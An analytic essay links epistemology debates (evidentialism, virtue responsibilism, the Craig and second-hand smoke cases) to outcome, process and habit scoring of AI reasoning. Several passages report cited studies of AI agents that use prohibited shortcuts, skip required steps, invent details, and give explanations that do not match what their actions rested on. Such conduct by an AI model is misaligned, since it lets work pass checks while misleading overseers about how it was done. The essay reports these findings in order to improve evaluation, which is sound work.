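# Judging AI Reasoning by Consistent Habits or by Each Answer

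## Answers, reasoning and habits: what can be judged

A teacher can judge a pupil's reasoning by the answer, the working that led to it, or how the pupil tends to approach problems over a whole year. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have long disagreed about how much each of these matters to whether a belief is reasonable. AI developers face a related choice when they decide whether to score a model's final answer, the steps it writes on the way, or its behaviour over many tasks.

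Suppose a pharmacist asks a language model whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. The pharmacy's software gives the model access to a file of known drug interactions. The model correctly answers that the drugs are safe together, but it never opens the file.

Whether this answer is true, whether the available evidence supports it, whether the model reached it from that evidence, and whether the model usually checks are four separate questions. The answer is true. The evidence also supports it, at least if "available" means within reach, because the table lists no interaction for the pair. But the model can't have reached the answer from that evidence, since it never read the table. Nobody can tell from one exchange whether the model usually checks. It may open the file for 99 pairs in 100 and have skipped it here, or it may never open the file.

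Tests on real patient records show something similar. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 audit cases drawn from de-identified hospital records, with questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol, and logged everything the systems retrieved. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. When a correct verdict counted only if the system had also avoided a list of prohibited shortcuts, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed. The system that lost most had used a prohibited shortcut in roughly one in five of its correct verdicts. Even this stricter scoring could miss the pharmacist's case, because it penalises leaving out a required step only if one of the prohibitions happens to cover it.

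### Evidence and well-founded belief

A belief is justified, in the sense that matters here, when it is reasonable to hold given the aim of getting at the truth. On the most direct account, evidentialism, a person is justified in believing a proposition at a given time if and only if their evidence at that time supports it.

Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, defended a version of evidentialism that also covers disbelief and suspension of judgement. Someone who looks at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that there is something green in front of them. The evidence on whether the number of ducks in existence is even is equally balanced, so the attitude that fits it is to suspend judgement. Chatrath and colleagues let systems suspend judgement in their test by answering that the record lacked the data or that the case remained medically ambiguous. All 16 systems suspended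 judgement too rarely. They gave definite answers in cases that called for deferral at a higher rate than they deferred in cases with a definite answer.

Much depends on what "S's evidence" means. A table in an unopened file is evidence in the everyday sense, as a fingerprint is, but evidentialists use the word more narrowly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evidentialism*, only information that a person in some sense mentally possesses can affect what that person is justified in believing. On that reading, the table was not part of the pharmacy model's evidence, which consisted of whatever it had retained from training about the two drugs.

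Philosophers disagree about whether a stored memory counts as evidence when the person cannot recall it. In one example, someone heard reliable testimony fifteen years ago that a certain newscaster gets most stories wrong. The person can no longer recall this, and now judges the newscaster reliable because most newscasters are. That judgement is unjustified if stored memories count as evidence, but it may be justified if only what is before the mind counts. An intermediate view counts whatever the person can easily bring to mind on reflection. A language model has a roughly similar division between the text it is processing and what it could produce from training if asked the right question. The evidentialist principle alone does not settle how much of this counts as evidence.

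If the software instead pastes the whole table into the model's prompt, there is a better case for saying that the model has the evidence, and the evidence supports the answer. But the model might still have answered "safe" because the two drug names resemble names that usually appear in reassuring sentences. Feldman and Conee describe a man, Alfred, in much the same position. He is justified in believing p and that if p then q, but he believes q only because he likes the sound of the sentence. They say his belief in q is justified, since his evidence supports it, but defective because it is not well-founded.

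A well-founded belief is one that the evidence supports and that the person holds because of that evidence. More exactly, the belief must be justified for the person at the time, and it must be based on a body of evidence that the person has at that time and that the belief fits. The person must also have no larger body of evidence, containing the first, that the belief fails to fit. This last condition rules out selective reading. A model fails to meet it if it relies on one reassuring row of a table when it has also read a footnote warning about patients with kidney disease.

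Silva and Oliveira draw the same distinction under other names in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. They separate having justification to believe something (propositional justification) from justifiedly believing it (doxastic justification). Someone can have the first without holding the belief.

None of this requires the belief to be true. Jason Baehr, in *Evidentialism, Vice, and Virtue* (2009), describes a fairly standard account on which evidence supports a claim when it makes the claim more probable than not, so a supported claim can still be false. Suppose the interaction table is right about 98% of pairs, and a model reads it faithfully every time with no sign of which rows are wrong. Over 1,000 pairs, the model will give about 20 false answers, but all 1,000 will be well-founded. Outcome scoring, which depends only on the final answer, penalizes the 20 false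 answers even though an evidentialist would find no fault with them.

Outcome scoring can also give full marks to an unjustified belief. Feldman and Conee point out that a person can believe something unsubstantiated in a reckless attempt to hit on the truth, and happen to be right. So outcome scoring is not evidentialism applied to machines, as four versions of the pharmacy case show.

| What the model does | Is the answer true? | Does the evidence it has support the answer? | Outcome score | Well-founded? |
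|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an accurate table and follows it | Yes | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| Reads a table with an undetectable misprint and follows it | No | Yes | Fail | Yes |
| Has the accurate table in its prompt but answers from the sound of the names | Yes | Yes | Pass | No |
| Has no evidence about either drug and guesses | Yes | No | Pass | No |

The "more probable than not" threshold causes some trouble here. If a model has good evidence that nine in ten pairs of drugs are harmless, "safe" meets the threshold for an ordinary pair even if the model never looks that pair up, and a pharmacist would want it to check. Evidentialists have some possible replies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that knowledge may need much stronger support than justification does, and that Stewart Cohen lets the required degree of support vary with the standards of the conversation, which would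 presumably be high in a pharmacy.

### Two kinds of intellectual virtue

Virtue epistemologists explain a belief's epistemic status by the traits that led the thinker to hold it, but they disagree about which traits to consider.

Virtue reliabilists hold that intellectual virtues are abilities, such as good memory, that reliably produce true beliefs. Ernest Sosa, who brought the idea into contemporary epistemology in 1980, defines a virtue as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Virtue Epistemology*). In a longer definition, he ties each virtue to an environment, a field of propositions and a set of conditions, so excellent eyesight may be a virtue for judging the colour of a lawn at noon but not at midnight. John Greco counts acquired habits as well as innate faculties as virtues, and lists various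 kinds of good reasoning alongside perception and memory.

Sosa also compares believing to archery. A shot can hit the target, it can be skilful, and it can hit because it was skilful. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Virtue Epistemology*, knowledge is belief that is true because the believer is competent. That competence is a lasting disposition, but it explains why a single belief is true.

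Virtue responsibilists hold that traits of intellectual character, such as carefulness and open-mindedness, are central to judging thinkers and their beliefs. *Recent Work on Virtue Epistemology* (Axtell, 1997) describes Lorraine Code's *Epistemic Responsibility* (1987) as the first explicit version of the view. Code considers responsibility the chief intellectual virtue. For James Montmarquet, the chief virtue is conscientiousness, a desire for truth and for the avoidance of error. He adds impartiality, sobriety and courage because the desire alone could turn a person into a fanatic. Linda Zagzebski holds that a virtue requires both a motive and success. An open-minded person, for instance, wants the truth and, because of that desire, actually weighs the merits of views that conflict with their own. Baehr also defines a virtue as a character trait, one that adds to a person's worth as a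 thinker because it involves a positive orientation towards things such as truth and knowledge (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Inquiring Mind*).

Responsibilists disagree about whether a virtue must reliably achieve its ends. Zagzebski holds that it must, but Montmarquet disagrees. He argues that if a demon had arranged the world so that careful inquiry led away from the truth, we would not start to think of Galileo as intellectually vicious, and that Ptolemy seems about as virtuous an inquirer as Newton despite having got much less right. Anyone who wants to reward careful habits in a machine faces the same question of whether opening the table, for example, earns credit because it raises accuracy or because someone who cared about the truth would do it.

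Reliabilists and responsibilists can judge the pharmacy case differently. If the model's recall of drug interactions is extremely accurate, a reliabilist can say that its unchecked answer came from an intellectual virtue. A responsibilist will say that a careful pharmacist would have opened the file. The two schools often agree in practice, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that reliabilists should count many character traits as virtues by their own standard, since thoroughness and persistence do a great deal to explain how scientists reach difficult truths. Virtue theorists can also still require evidence. Baehr keeps the evidentialist principle and adds that, under certain conditions, justification also requires intellectually virtuous conduct.

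### A moment, an episode, a character

The dispute is partly about whether to evaluate a thinker's state at one instant (momentary evaluation) or their conduct over a stretch of time (cross-time evaluation). Swinburne (2011), in *Evidence*, calls a belief synchronically justified if it has good grounds when the person holds it. A belief is diachronically justified if it also results from proper past practices, such as adequately investigating the issue.

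Swinburne classes evidentialism as a theory of momentary justification, and Feldman and Conee agree in substance, since their principle concerns the evidence a person has, "however one came to possess that evidence". If the model's training gave it good evidence about the two drugs, its failure to open the table doesn't affect whether its answer is justified at that moment. Someone judging the model's reasoning across time would fault it for poor investigation. Responsibilists argue for this kind of judgment with examples of careless inquirers whose evidence looks good only because they never looked for more.

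But "cross-time" covers two different spans. An investigation of one drug pair may take a few seconds and ends with the answer. A character trait shows itself over many investigations. Axtell notes that ascribing a virtue to someone requires dispositions "that are not fleeting". A single investigation can be more or less careful than the reasoner usually is. Swinburne's example of an adequate investigation belongs to the shorter span, and the traits that interest Code and Zagzebski belong to the longer one.

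### Scoring outcomes, processes and habits

AI developers' methods fall along the same scale. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the question to the final answer, and a trace is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Outcome scoring grades only the final answer. Process scoring grades the steps of the reasoning within one episode, and the grader can be a person, a program or a process reward model (a model trained to score another model's steps). Habit scoring grades patterns of reasoning over many episodes, where a habit is a stable disposition to inquire or reason in a certain way when the occasion calls for it.

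*trajectory-judge* (2026) has language models audit a customer-support agent under outcome scoring and process scoring. In the outcome condition, the judge sees the customer's goal and the agent's final reply, and is told not to find fault merely because it cannot verify a step. In the process condition, the judge sees every thought, tool call and result, and is told that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure". The faults it can report include skipping a required step and asserting something that no observation supports.

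Recent writers mostly avoid the question of whether a model believes anything. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) assigns warrant, a graded kind of support distinct from truth, to a recommendation in its context rather than to a belief. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies epistemic terms to measurable properties of a model's output. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats machine virtues as functional dispositions in output rather than psychological traits. This treatment is enough for the comparison with scoring methods, though it leaves the motives that Zagzebski requires for virtue without an obvious counterpart.

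With that allowance, outcome scoring checks whether answers are true, process scoring comes closest to testing whether a belief is well founded, and habit scoring comes closest to what responsibilists have in mind. These matches are inexact in several places.

A process score for a single trace judges one episode, so process scoring is not the responsibilists' method, even though it looks at how the model went about the task. An evidentialist who requires well-founded belief can endorse it without holding any view about character, because that requirement already concerns whether the belief rests on the evidence. Virtue reliabilism doesn't correspond neatly to any one kind of scoring. A model's accuracy over ten thousand drug pairs is good evidence of a reliable ability, but that total consists entirely of outcome scores. Only habit scoring needs many episodes, since outcome and process scores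 can be averaged but can also be given to a single answer or trace.

A trace can also mislead readers about what the answer was based on. Chacón Sartori tested models on two engineering tasks and compared how often their actions worked with how often their explanations matched the measurements. On compiler optimisation, where a model can observe little of the underlying machinery, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. On tuning the settings for a training run, the rate of correct explanations was 30 points higher than the success rate. The combined 61-point swing has a wide confidence interval, from 33 to 91 points, and the study covered only two tasks. Still, correct explanations and successful actions clearly do not always go together. Chacón Sartori concludes that an explanation should also bear a proper basing relation to the action, which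 is the same problem as in Alfred's case. Marking the written steps does not establish that relation. Chatrath and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by scoring logged actions, which at least show whether a system retrieved a record.

Some of what process scoring catches has little to do with justification. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer-service runs that had earned a perfect outcome score. In 11 instances the agent skipped a required calculator and did the sum in its text, for example adding $248 and $259 to get $507. That breaks a sensible operator rule, but the sum is right, and working it out is a good basis for believing it. A far more common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which is compatible with every theory of justification.

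Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reported that 27% to 78% of three models' successes on a customer-service benchmark were "corrupt", meaning that the agent completed the task but violated at least one of six requirements. One requirement forbids inventing details such as prices, which would matter greatly to an evidentialist. Another is that the agent answer each of the customer's direct questions, which is a matter of good service. The range therefore doesn't measure how often the models gave unjustified answers.

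Habit scoring has its own difficulties, which a small experiment illustrates. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and tools such as symbolic solvers. In some trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. When the tools worked correctly and there was no checking step, both models got every graded problem right, so outcome scores did not show whether either model tended to check. With a corrupted result, accuracy fell to 72.4% for the weaker model and 81.5% for the stronger.

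The researchers then split success into two parts. Writing C for "the model checks" and S for "the final answer is correct",

P(S) = P(C) × P(S given C) + P(not C) × P(S given not C).

When the models could call on a fresh reviewer but did not have to, they checked their work in 37 of 54 corrupted trials, by redoing the calculation, trying another method or asking the reviewer. They got all 37 of those right and 6 of the 17 they did not check, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. In a separate condition, a prompt told the models to reconsider before finishing. They checked in 50 of 55 trials and got all 55 right, but because they were told to reconsider, this is weak evidence of what they do unprompted.

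Whether the model usually checks depends on P(C), which can't be measured from a single episode. The 68.5% is still a weak measure of a habit, because it pools two models and comes only from trials with a wrong tool result. Some of those results may have looked odd enough to prompt a second look, whereas nothing looked odd in the pharmacy case. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also warn that agents may call a verifier mainly when an error is already easy to spot, and that the link between checking and accuracy is a correlation.

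A developer who scores habits must also decide which episodes to count together. Feldman and Conee raised a similar problem for reliabilism with the example of Jones, who sees a luminous frisbee one evening and persuades himself that it is a flying saucer. His belief is an instance of vision, which is generally reliable, of night vision of a nearby object, which is perhaps less so, and of believing in a flying saucer against obvious counter-evidence, which is not reliable at all. Whether a reliable process produced his belief depends on which of these processes we judge. Similarly, if a model opens interaction tables almost every time, opens other files half the time and hardly ever rechecks a calculator, whether it "usually checks" depends on which of these the developer counts.

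## Thought experiments about careless inquirers

Responsibilists have argued against evidentialism mainly by imagining people whose beliefs fit their evidence but who gathered or handled that evidence badly. If such a belief is unjustified, then justification requires more than fit with the evidence.

Hilary Kornblith's example is a headstrong young physicist who cannot stand criticism. After he presents a paper, a senior colleague raises a devastating objection. The physicist is so absorbed in his success that he doesn't hear it, and he goes on believing his theory. Kornblith holds that the belief is now unjustified because it results from irresponsible conduct.

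Feldman and Conee reply that the verdict depends on whether the physicist notices his senior colleague objecting, which the story doesn't specify. If he does notice, he has some evidence against his theory even if he takes in none of the words, and an evidentialist can agree that his belief may have lost its justification. If he is too busy admiring his own paper to notice, his evidence is the same as before he stood up to speak, and his belief is as justified as it was then. They say he may be "an unpleasant fellow", but that is a judgement of his character.

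Suppose instead that the physicist would have listened eagerly, but a passing lorry drowned out the objection and he never knew that anyone had spoken. He has the same evidence as the vain physicist who didn't notice the objection, so an evidentialist must give the two beliefs the same standing. For Kornblith, only the vain physicist's belief is unjustified. Both verdicts are appealing, because the vain physicist has plainly done something wrong, yet he has learned nothing that makes his theory look less likely.

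### Craig and the unread books

Trent Dougherty, an evidentialist, describes a case that looks worse for evidentialism because this time the inquirer hears that there is an objection. In *Reducing Responsibility* (2010), his friend "Craig" believes that the major animal species were created separately some 6,000 to 8,000 years ago. Craig has read very narrowly on the subject. He grew up in a community that seemed reliable, shared the belief and had reasonable-sounding explanations for why outsiders deny it. Dougherty imagines telling Craig that a couple of books expose serious flaws in the arguments for a young earth, and Craig refusing to read them.

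Hallam (2016), in *Virtue, Evidence, and Epistemic Justification*, explains why Craig's case is a problem for evidentialists. Craig's belief seems to become less justified when he refuses the books. But he hasn't read them, so he seems to have no new evidence, and evidentialists hold that justification can't change unless the evidence does.

Hallam also doubts that Craig's belief was justified to begin with. Someone who hears a reliable forecast of a 51% chance of rain has evidence that favours rain but, as Feldman himself says, is not yet justified in believing that it will rain. We can stipulate that Craig's upbringing gave him strong enough evidence, but readers who find his belief unreasonable may be rejecting that stipulation rather than reacting to the books.

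Dougherty answers the problem with the Identity Thesis, which holds that every case of epistemic irresponsibility is really either moral irresponsibility or instrumental irrationality, a failure to take the means to one's own ends. He argues for it on grounds of simplicity. Everyone already accepts that beliefs can fail to fit the evidence, that people can do wrong and that people can act against their own aims. If one of these faults explains what is wrong with Craig, there is no reason to add another kind of norm. Dougherty offers three such explanations. Axtell (2011), one of the responsibilists under attack, disputes all three in *Recovering Responsibility*.

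Dougherty first suggests that Craig's evidence did change, because a friend whom Craig knows to be reliable has told him that some of his beliefs are false, and "evidence of evidence is evidence". Axtell finds this ad hoc. Nobody has shown that one conversation takes Craig's belief from justified to unjustified. Craig's case for the belief probably mixes analogies between organisms and designed objects with appeals to the Bible, and there is no agreed way to weigh that mixture against a friend's word. Disagreement often weakens a belief's support without destroying it. Craig had also heard about the matter before, since Dougherty mentions having "often recommended" such books.

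Axtell's objection works against the claim that Craig's belief goes from justified to unjustified, but justification comes in degrees, so Dougherty needs to claim only that the belief becomes less justified. Suppose Craig starts out 95% confident, and his friend is three times as likely to say this if Craig's view is false as if it is true. The odds in favour of his view should then fall from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, and his confidence to about 86%. If he stays at 95%, his confidence no longer fits his evidence, and the evidentialist can explain why his belief is less justified. But Craig could instead lower his confidence to 86%, keep his belief and still refuse to read. Dougherty accepts this possibility, so he needs his other explanations.

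One is that Craig fails by his own standards. He wants the truth about the age of the earth, he has reason to think the books would help him find it, and reading them would take little effort. He is irrational in the same way as someone who wants to catch a train but won't look at the timetable. Dougherty adds that there is no general duty to seek truths. Many are not worth the trouble, and which ones are worth it depends on what people care about or owe to others.

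Axtell replies that any pursuit of an aim can be described in terms of means and ends, so describing a fault this way hardly shows that it is merely practical. When the aim is truth, the same failure can be both instrumental and epistemic. Some philosophers take epistemic rationality to be instrumental rationality directed at goals such as true belief, and on their view Dougherty's description of Craig confirms that the criticism is epistemic. Axtell also asks how long someone who parked a car on the street yesterday remains justified in believing that it is still there. He says that checking now and then affects how confident the owner can reasonably be.

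The car seems a weak test of the two views, because an evidentialist can explain it easily. The owner knows that a day has passed and that people steal and tow cars, so her evidence already supports less confidence than it did yesterday. Something similar may apply to Craig. Hallam notes that evidence of having gathered one's evidence in a biased way is part of one's total evidence, and can undermine a belief that the rest supports. Craig knows that he turned the books down. If he also realises that he has only heard one side, his belief fits his evidence less well than it did. This is harder to say if he never considers whether he has heard only one side.

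If Craig doesn't much care about the truth on this question, though, Dougherty classes his fault as moral, because Craig might, for instance, owe his children an accurate account of the world. Axtell thinks this gets people's reactions backwards, since most of us would call Craig intellectually irresponsible without being sure that he had done anything morally wrong. A moral worry, such as what Craig might do because of his belief, could be the reason for examining how he reasons. But we would then ask whether he wanted the truth and whether he guarded against known biases, and these are intellectual standards.

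Dougherty later answered that the habit of overfeeding a cat doesn't call for a special category of "feline irresponsibility", and that underfeeding a mind is likewise "just a bad habit that involves a mind" (Hallam quotes both remarks). He is right that a new subject matter doesn't bring a new kind of norm. But truth is also the goal by which we judge whether beliefs are reasonable, and reading the books serves that goal. An evidentialist can reply that buying a better telescope serves it too, and nobody thinks an astronomer's beliefs are less justified because she doesn't have one.

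This exchange tends to conflate whether Craig's failing is epistemic with whether it makes his belief unjustified. Axtell may well be right that the failing is epistemic, but the telescope example suggests that this would not settle whether the belief is unjustified.

### Four beliefs about second-hand smoke

Jason Baehr's cases, which Hallam quotes from Baehr's 2011 book, concern the second question directly. In them, four people believe that second-hand smoke poses no serious health risk, and each has some evidence.

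In two of the cases, poor inquiry has limited the person's evidence. George is incurious and pays no attention to the news. He remembers learning from a reliable source, years ago, that much research had found no link between second-hand smoke and serious illness, and he has no reason to think that this has changed. Gerry follows the news and decides to check for himself, but he is gullible. He first finds a report by an organisation with large financial ties to the tobacco industry, and he sees nothing suspicious in it.

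The other two inquire reasonably well and then respond badly to what they find. Daphne, a hypochondriac whose parents both chain-smoked, can't bear the evidence of danger and quickly and genuinely forgets it. Doris can't forget it, but smoking is one of the few pleasures in her lonely life, and she distorts the evidence until the case against smoke looks weak to her. Baehr concludes that all four beliefs are unjustified in an important sense, although the evidence supports them from each person's own standpoint.

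Conee and Feldman answered in 2011 much as they had answered Kornblith. George and Gerry inquired badly, but the evidence they actually have still justifies their beliefs. Whether Daphne's belief is justified depends on what "suppressing" means. If she still has the evidence and refuses to attend to it, her total evidence doesn't support her belief. If she has lost it completely, she is in the same position as someone who never had it. Doris's belief is likewise justified if her distortions leave her with evidence that no longer counts against it.

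These answers reflect Feldman's view that any theory of justification must address what someone should believe now, whatever they ought to do about gathering more evidence. George remembers reassuring research and has no evidence against it. If he came to believe this afternoon that second-hand smoke is deadly, without having learned anything new, that belief would be stranger than his current one. This seems to me to answer Baehr's case directly, as long as the only choice is what to believe on the evidence George already has.

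Baehr can grant much of this, because *Evidentialism, Vice, and Virtue* argues only that support from the evidence isn't always enough for justification. He also doubts that there is a single concept of justification, and aims to show only that a belief can satisfy the evidentialist principle and still lack some variety of justification that evidentialists care about.

His amended principle has become known as Responsible Evidentialism. Simion (2024), in *Resistance to Evidence, Epistemic Responsibility, and Epistemic Vice*, gives the 2009 wording, and Hallam gives a slightly longer version from 2011. In substance, a person is justified in believing p at a time if and only if

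- the person's evidence at that time appears to them to support p, and
- if their own agency has contributed saliently to the evidence they have about p, they acted, in making that contribution, in a way consistent with intellectual virtue.

Baehr's first condition requires only that the evidence appear to support the belief, whereas Feldman and Conee's requires that the attitude actually fit the evidence. Doris easily satisfies Baehr's condition because her distortions make the evidence appear to support her belief.

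The "if" in the second condition exempts beliefs that simply happen to people from the demand for virtue. In Baehr's example, he is working in a well-lit study at night when the electricity fails. He immediately believes that the room has gone dark, and he doesn't need to be careful or open-minded to be justified. George's and Gerry's own conduct, by contrast, largely explains why they have the evidence they have. Almost everyone's reading habits have shaped their evidence about almost everything, and the word "saliently" in Baehr's formula leaves unclear how large the effect must be for virtue to be required.

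The last part requires only that the person's conduct be consistent with virtue, not that the person be virtuous. Someone who is usually careless can investigate one question carefully and form a justified belief. The clause "in making that contribution", which reflects the 2011 wording, limits the test to the conduct that shaped this particular evidence. If Gerry had been gullible only about horoscopes, his belief about smoke would pass the test. Baehr's principle therefore tests conduct in a particular episode of inquiry, although he describes his cases in terms of character.

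Hallam proposes a compromise in which a belief is justified if the evidence supports it and it is properly based on that evidence, but careful inquiry can make it more justified and careless inquiry less so. He argues that careful inquiry usually makes it more likely that the evidence it turns up isn't misleading. On this view George's belief is justified, though less than it might have been. Conee and Feldman would object that two people with identical evidence could then be justified to different degrees because of events that neither can now detect. Hallam accepts that consequence. His argument concerns reliability more than character, since it would apply equally to a careless method that someone used through no fault of their own.

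### Simion's objections

One of Simion's objections to Baehr concerns the word "consistent". Virtuous people sometimes fail. A courageous soldier may once hang back from the enemy's lines, and a fair-minded scientist may, on one bad day, dismiss a strong objection. If "consistent with virtue" means compatible with having the virtue, the scientist's dismissal qualifies, and Baehr's principle permits the kind of response to evidence that he wrote it to exclude. Asking what a virtuous person would do in the situation doesn't help, because the scientist is a virtuous person and this is what she did. Baehr could insist that virtuous people never fail in this way, but then only flawless people would have justified beliefs about anything they had looked into.

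Baehr has a way out, which is to judge the act and leave the agent aside. A dismissal can be unfair even when the person who makes it is usually fair, just as a generous person can leave a mean tip. The 2011 wording points towards this reading, because it ties the test to a particular contribution. But Baehr would then owe an account of what makes a single act fair or careful. If the answer is that a careful act takes proper account of the evidence within reach, a norm about evidence is doing the work, and "virtue" is a name for complying with it. A reviewer of Baehr's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related difficulty: intellectual virtues must themselves respond to reasons for belief, so the idea of a reason looks more fundamental than the idea of a virtue. (Whether a single good act needs a stable trait behind it is a separate dispute.)

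Simion also doubts that many of the so-called intellectual virtues are epistemic, because a norm can be about knowledge without being an epistemic norm. "Don't jump into a lake unless you know how to swim" is about what a person knows, but it is advice for staying alive. Similarly, if a driver must break a 30 mph limit to reach a bomb in time, the requirement is about speed, but it is a moral requirement rather than a traffic rule.

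The same can happen with virtues. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe an intellectual virtue of temperance and illustrate it with a slave-owner in Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* who looks away when enslaved women are nursing their infants. Simion points out that this restraint expresses respect for the women's privacy. It is a moral virtue that concerns gaining knowledge, and it leaves him knowing less. She proposes sorting norms and virtues by their associated goods, so an epistemic virtue must be associated with a good such as knowledge or true belief.

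This objection is stronger against some of the virtues responsibilists list than against others. Temperance, as Roberts and Wood describe it, fails Simion's test, but the thoroughness George lacks and the critical eye Gerry lacks seem to pass, because their value lies in helping people get things right. Her test may even count against Dougherty, since a norm requiring Craig to read the books looks epistemic if we sort norms by the goods they serve. Simion rejects the responsibilists' account of what goes wrong, but she is also sceptical that resistance to evidence is merely a moral failure, so she does not support the Identity Thesis.

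### Henry and the rule to follow the evidence

In all these cases the person at least believes what their evidence seems to them to support, for the reasons they have. Keith DeRose describes someone who doesn't, to argue against Feldman's rule that anyone who takes any attitude towards a proposition ought to take the one their current evidence supports. Hallam sets out the exchange in detail.

In one thought experiment, Henry believes that a man he hates has done something horrible. He has excellent evidence for this but has never considered how it bears on the matter. He believes it because of other, very poor evidence, which looks strong to him only because he wants the accusation to be true. He has also been negligent, since he could easily have found, and should have found, evidence against the accusation that would have outweighed everything in its favour. DeRose thinks it obvious that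 Henry ought not to believe the accusation at all, but Feldman's rule implies that he ought to.

Conee and Feldman stand by the rule and explain the contrary reaction by other criticisms of Henry. He should not base his belief on the bad evidence, and he should not have formed it as he did. He should also have more evidence, although they regard this as a practical criticism of how he gathered it. They say none of this shows that he should not hold the belief.

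This reply is convincing about Henry's bad reasoning. Like Alfred, who believed a conclusion because of how the sentence sounded, Henry has a belief that his evidence supports but that isn't well-founded. Henry's negligence is a harder problem for Feldman because of how Feldman explains epistemic "oughts". He says that forming beliefs is something people do, and that anyone who does it ought to do it right. DeRose replies that gathering evidence well is part of doing it right, and that Henry is doing it badly in almost every respect. He suggests that Feldman's rule suits the narrower job of an evidence-processor. DeRose seems to have the stronger argument. Feldman can keep the rule, but he needs another explanation of its authority.

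DeRose attributes people's conflicting intuitions about such cases to an ambiguity in "ought", while *Completing Epistemic Oughts* (2014) attributes them to incompleteness. Perhaps "Henry ought not to believe it" is like "Henry is tall enough", which is neither true nor false until someone says for what. The argument depends on denying that a person must grasp the connection between evidence and a proposition for the evidence to support it. If this were required, the excellent evidence Henry has never thought about might not support his belief at all.

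### Are norms of inquiry epistemic?

Feldman has a principled reason for leaving out evidence-gathering. He argues that if the basic epistemic goal is to have reasonable beliefs, nothing follows about gathering evidence as a means to it. A person with very little evidence can meet that goal perfectly by suspending judgement about most things. Feldman does not measure success by truth either. *Feldman on the Epistemic Value of Truth* quotes him as saying that someone who "reasons badly and stumbles onto a truth" has not succeeded epistemically.

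Axtell's chapter in *Evidentialism and its Discontents* (2011) calls this conception of the goal too narrow. Virtue epistemologists often count understanding among the goals of inquiry, and nobody comes to understand geology by responding impeccably to whatever evidence turns up. If understanding is an epistemic good, it is hard to see why the habits that lead to it should count as merely practical. Feldman's conclusion follows from his goal, so the dispute is about whether to accept that goal.

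More recently the dispute has broadened to include "zetetic" norms, the norms that govern inquiry. Jane Friedman, in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), argues that these conflict with familiar norms of belief. In her example, someone stands in the street counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She constantly receives evidence about passers-by, traffic and the weather, and the usual norms allow her to form any belief that this evidence supports. But to finish the count she has to ignore nearly all of it. Friedman thinks the question of how to inquire is part of epistemology, so she sees the conflict as a reason to reconsider the usual norms. David Thorstad, by contrast, argues in *There Are No Epistemic Norms of Inquiry* (2022) that although there are better and worse ways to inquire, the norms of inquiry are not epistemic.

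Craig is a difficult case even for someone who sides with Friedman. Her basic principle is that people who want to figure something out ought to take the necessary means, but Craig isn't trying to figure out the age of the earth because he thinks he already knows it. Criticising him requires a stronger norm about when people should reopen a question they regard as closed. Dougherty's instrumental explanation has the same limitation, since it too applies only if Craig still wants to find out.

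Work on epistemic blame also bears on the Identity Thesis, because if people can deserve a distinctively epistemic kind of blame, there is presumably a distinctively epistemic kind of fault. *Epistemic Blame* surveys four approaches to what such blame is and describes the field as growing but controversial. *Epistemically blameworthy belief* grants that moral and social norms apply to belief, but argues that some people are blameworthy for a belief in a way that is not plausibly moral or social. Cardiff University's *Can People Be Epistemically Blameworthy?*, a post based on a 2021 article by Adam Piovarchy, adds that people who blame others for their beliefs are tempted to invent moral reasons for doing so, when sometimes a belief is bad just because of how the person formed it. That would reverse Dougherty's third explanation, that we mistake moral criticism for intellectual criticism.

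On one popular account, blaming someone epistemically means changing one's relationship with them, for example by relying less on what they say. In *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, Heil (2025) contrasts this account with a new explanation of why we trust irrational people less. There is room for another explanation, since people stop relying on a broken thermometer without blaming it, and Craig's friend might stop asking him about fossils without blaming him either. Buckley (2025) argues in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility* that people can be epistemically responsible even for things that don't reflect who they are. If so, we could hold Craig responsible for refusing the books without judging his character.

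None of this would refute evidentialism as an account of justification, because whether someone deserves blame for a belief is a separate question from whether the belief is justified. Feldman and Conee describe a paranoid man who believes that someone is spying on him because he has an uncontrollable desire for attention. He doesn't deserve blame, but his belief is unjustified. Hallam borrows a similar example from Bruce Russell, about a woman who grows up in a society that teaches her to trust an oracle. If a belief can be unjustified though its holder is blameless, an evidentialist can also say that Craig deserves blame, even epistemic blame, for how he came to hold a justified belief.

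### When both sides explain the same verdict

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that George has been lazy, that he should have paid more attention, and that his evidence favours his belief. Baehr concludes that the belief is unjustified, while Conee and Feldman conclude that it is justified but George is a poor inquirer. Both theories predict the reaction that something is wrong with George, so that reaction can't decide between them.

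Dougherty would break the tie by appealing to simplicity. But a simpler theory is preferable only if it explains the same facts equally well, and one of the disputed facts is whether people's criticism of Craig is intellectual or moral. People who share Axtell's reaction will think Dougherty has left something out. He can say they are mistaken about their own criticism, but then he needs evidence that doesn't depend on his theory. If Baehr is right that there are several concepts of justification, the two verdicts on George may not conflict.

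Comparing two cases is more informative than considering one. George can be compared with Gus, who lives so remotely that no news of the research has reached him. Gus remembers the same reassuring source and has no more reason than George to think that anything has changed, but he is curious and careful. Evidentialists must say that the two beliefs are equally justified. Baehr's principle implies that only Gus's belief is justified, while Hallam's view implies that both are justified but Gus's more so. Readers who think worse of George but no worse of his belief agree with the evidentialists. Those who think the belief itself is worse must explain why, given that both men have the same grounds.

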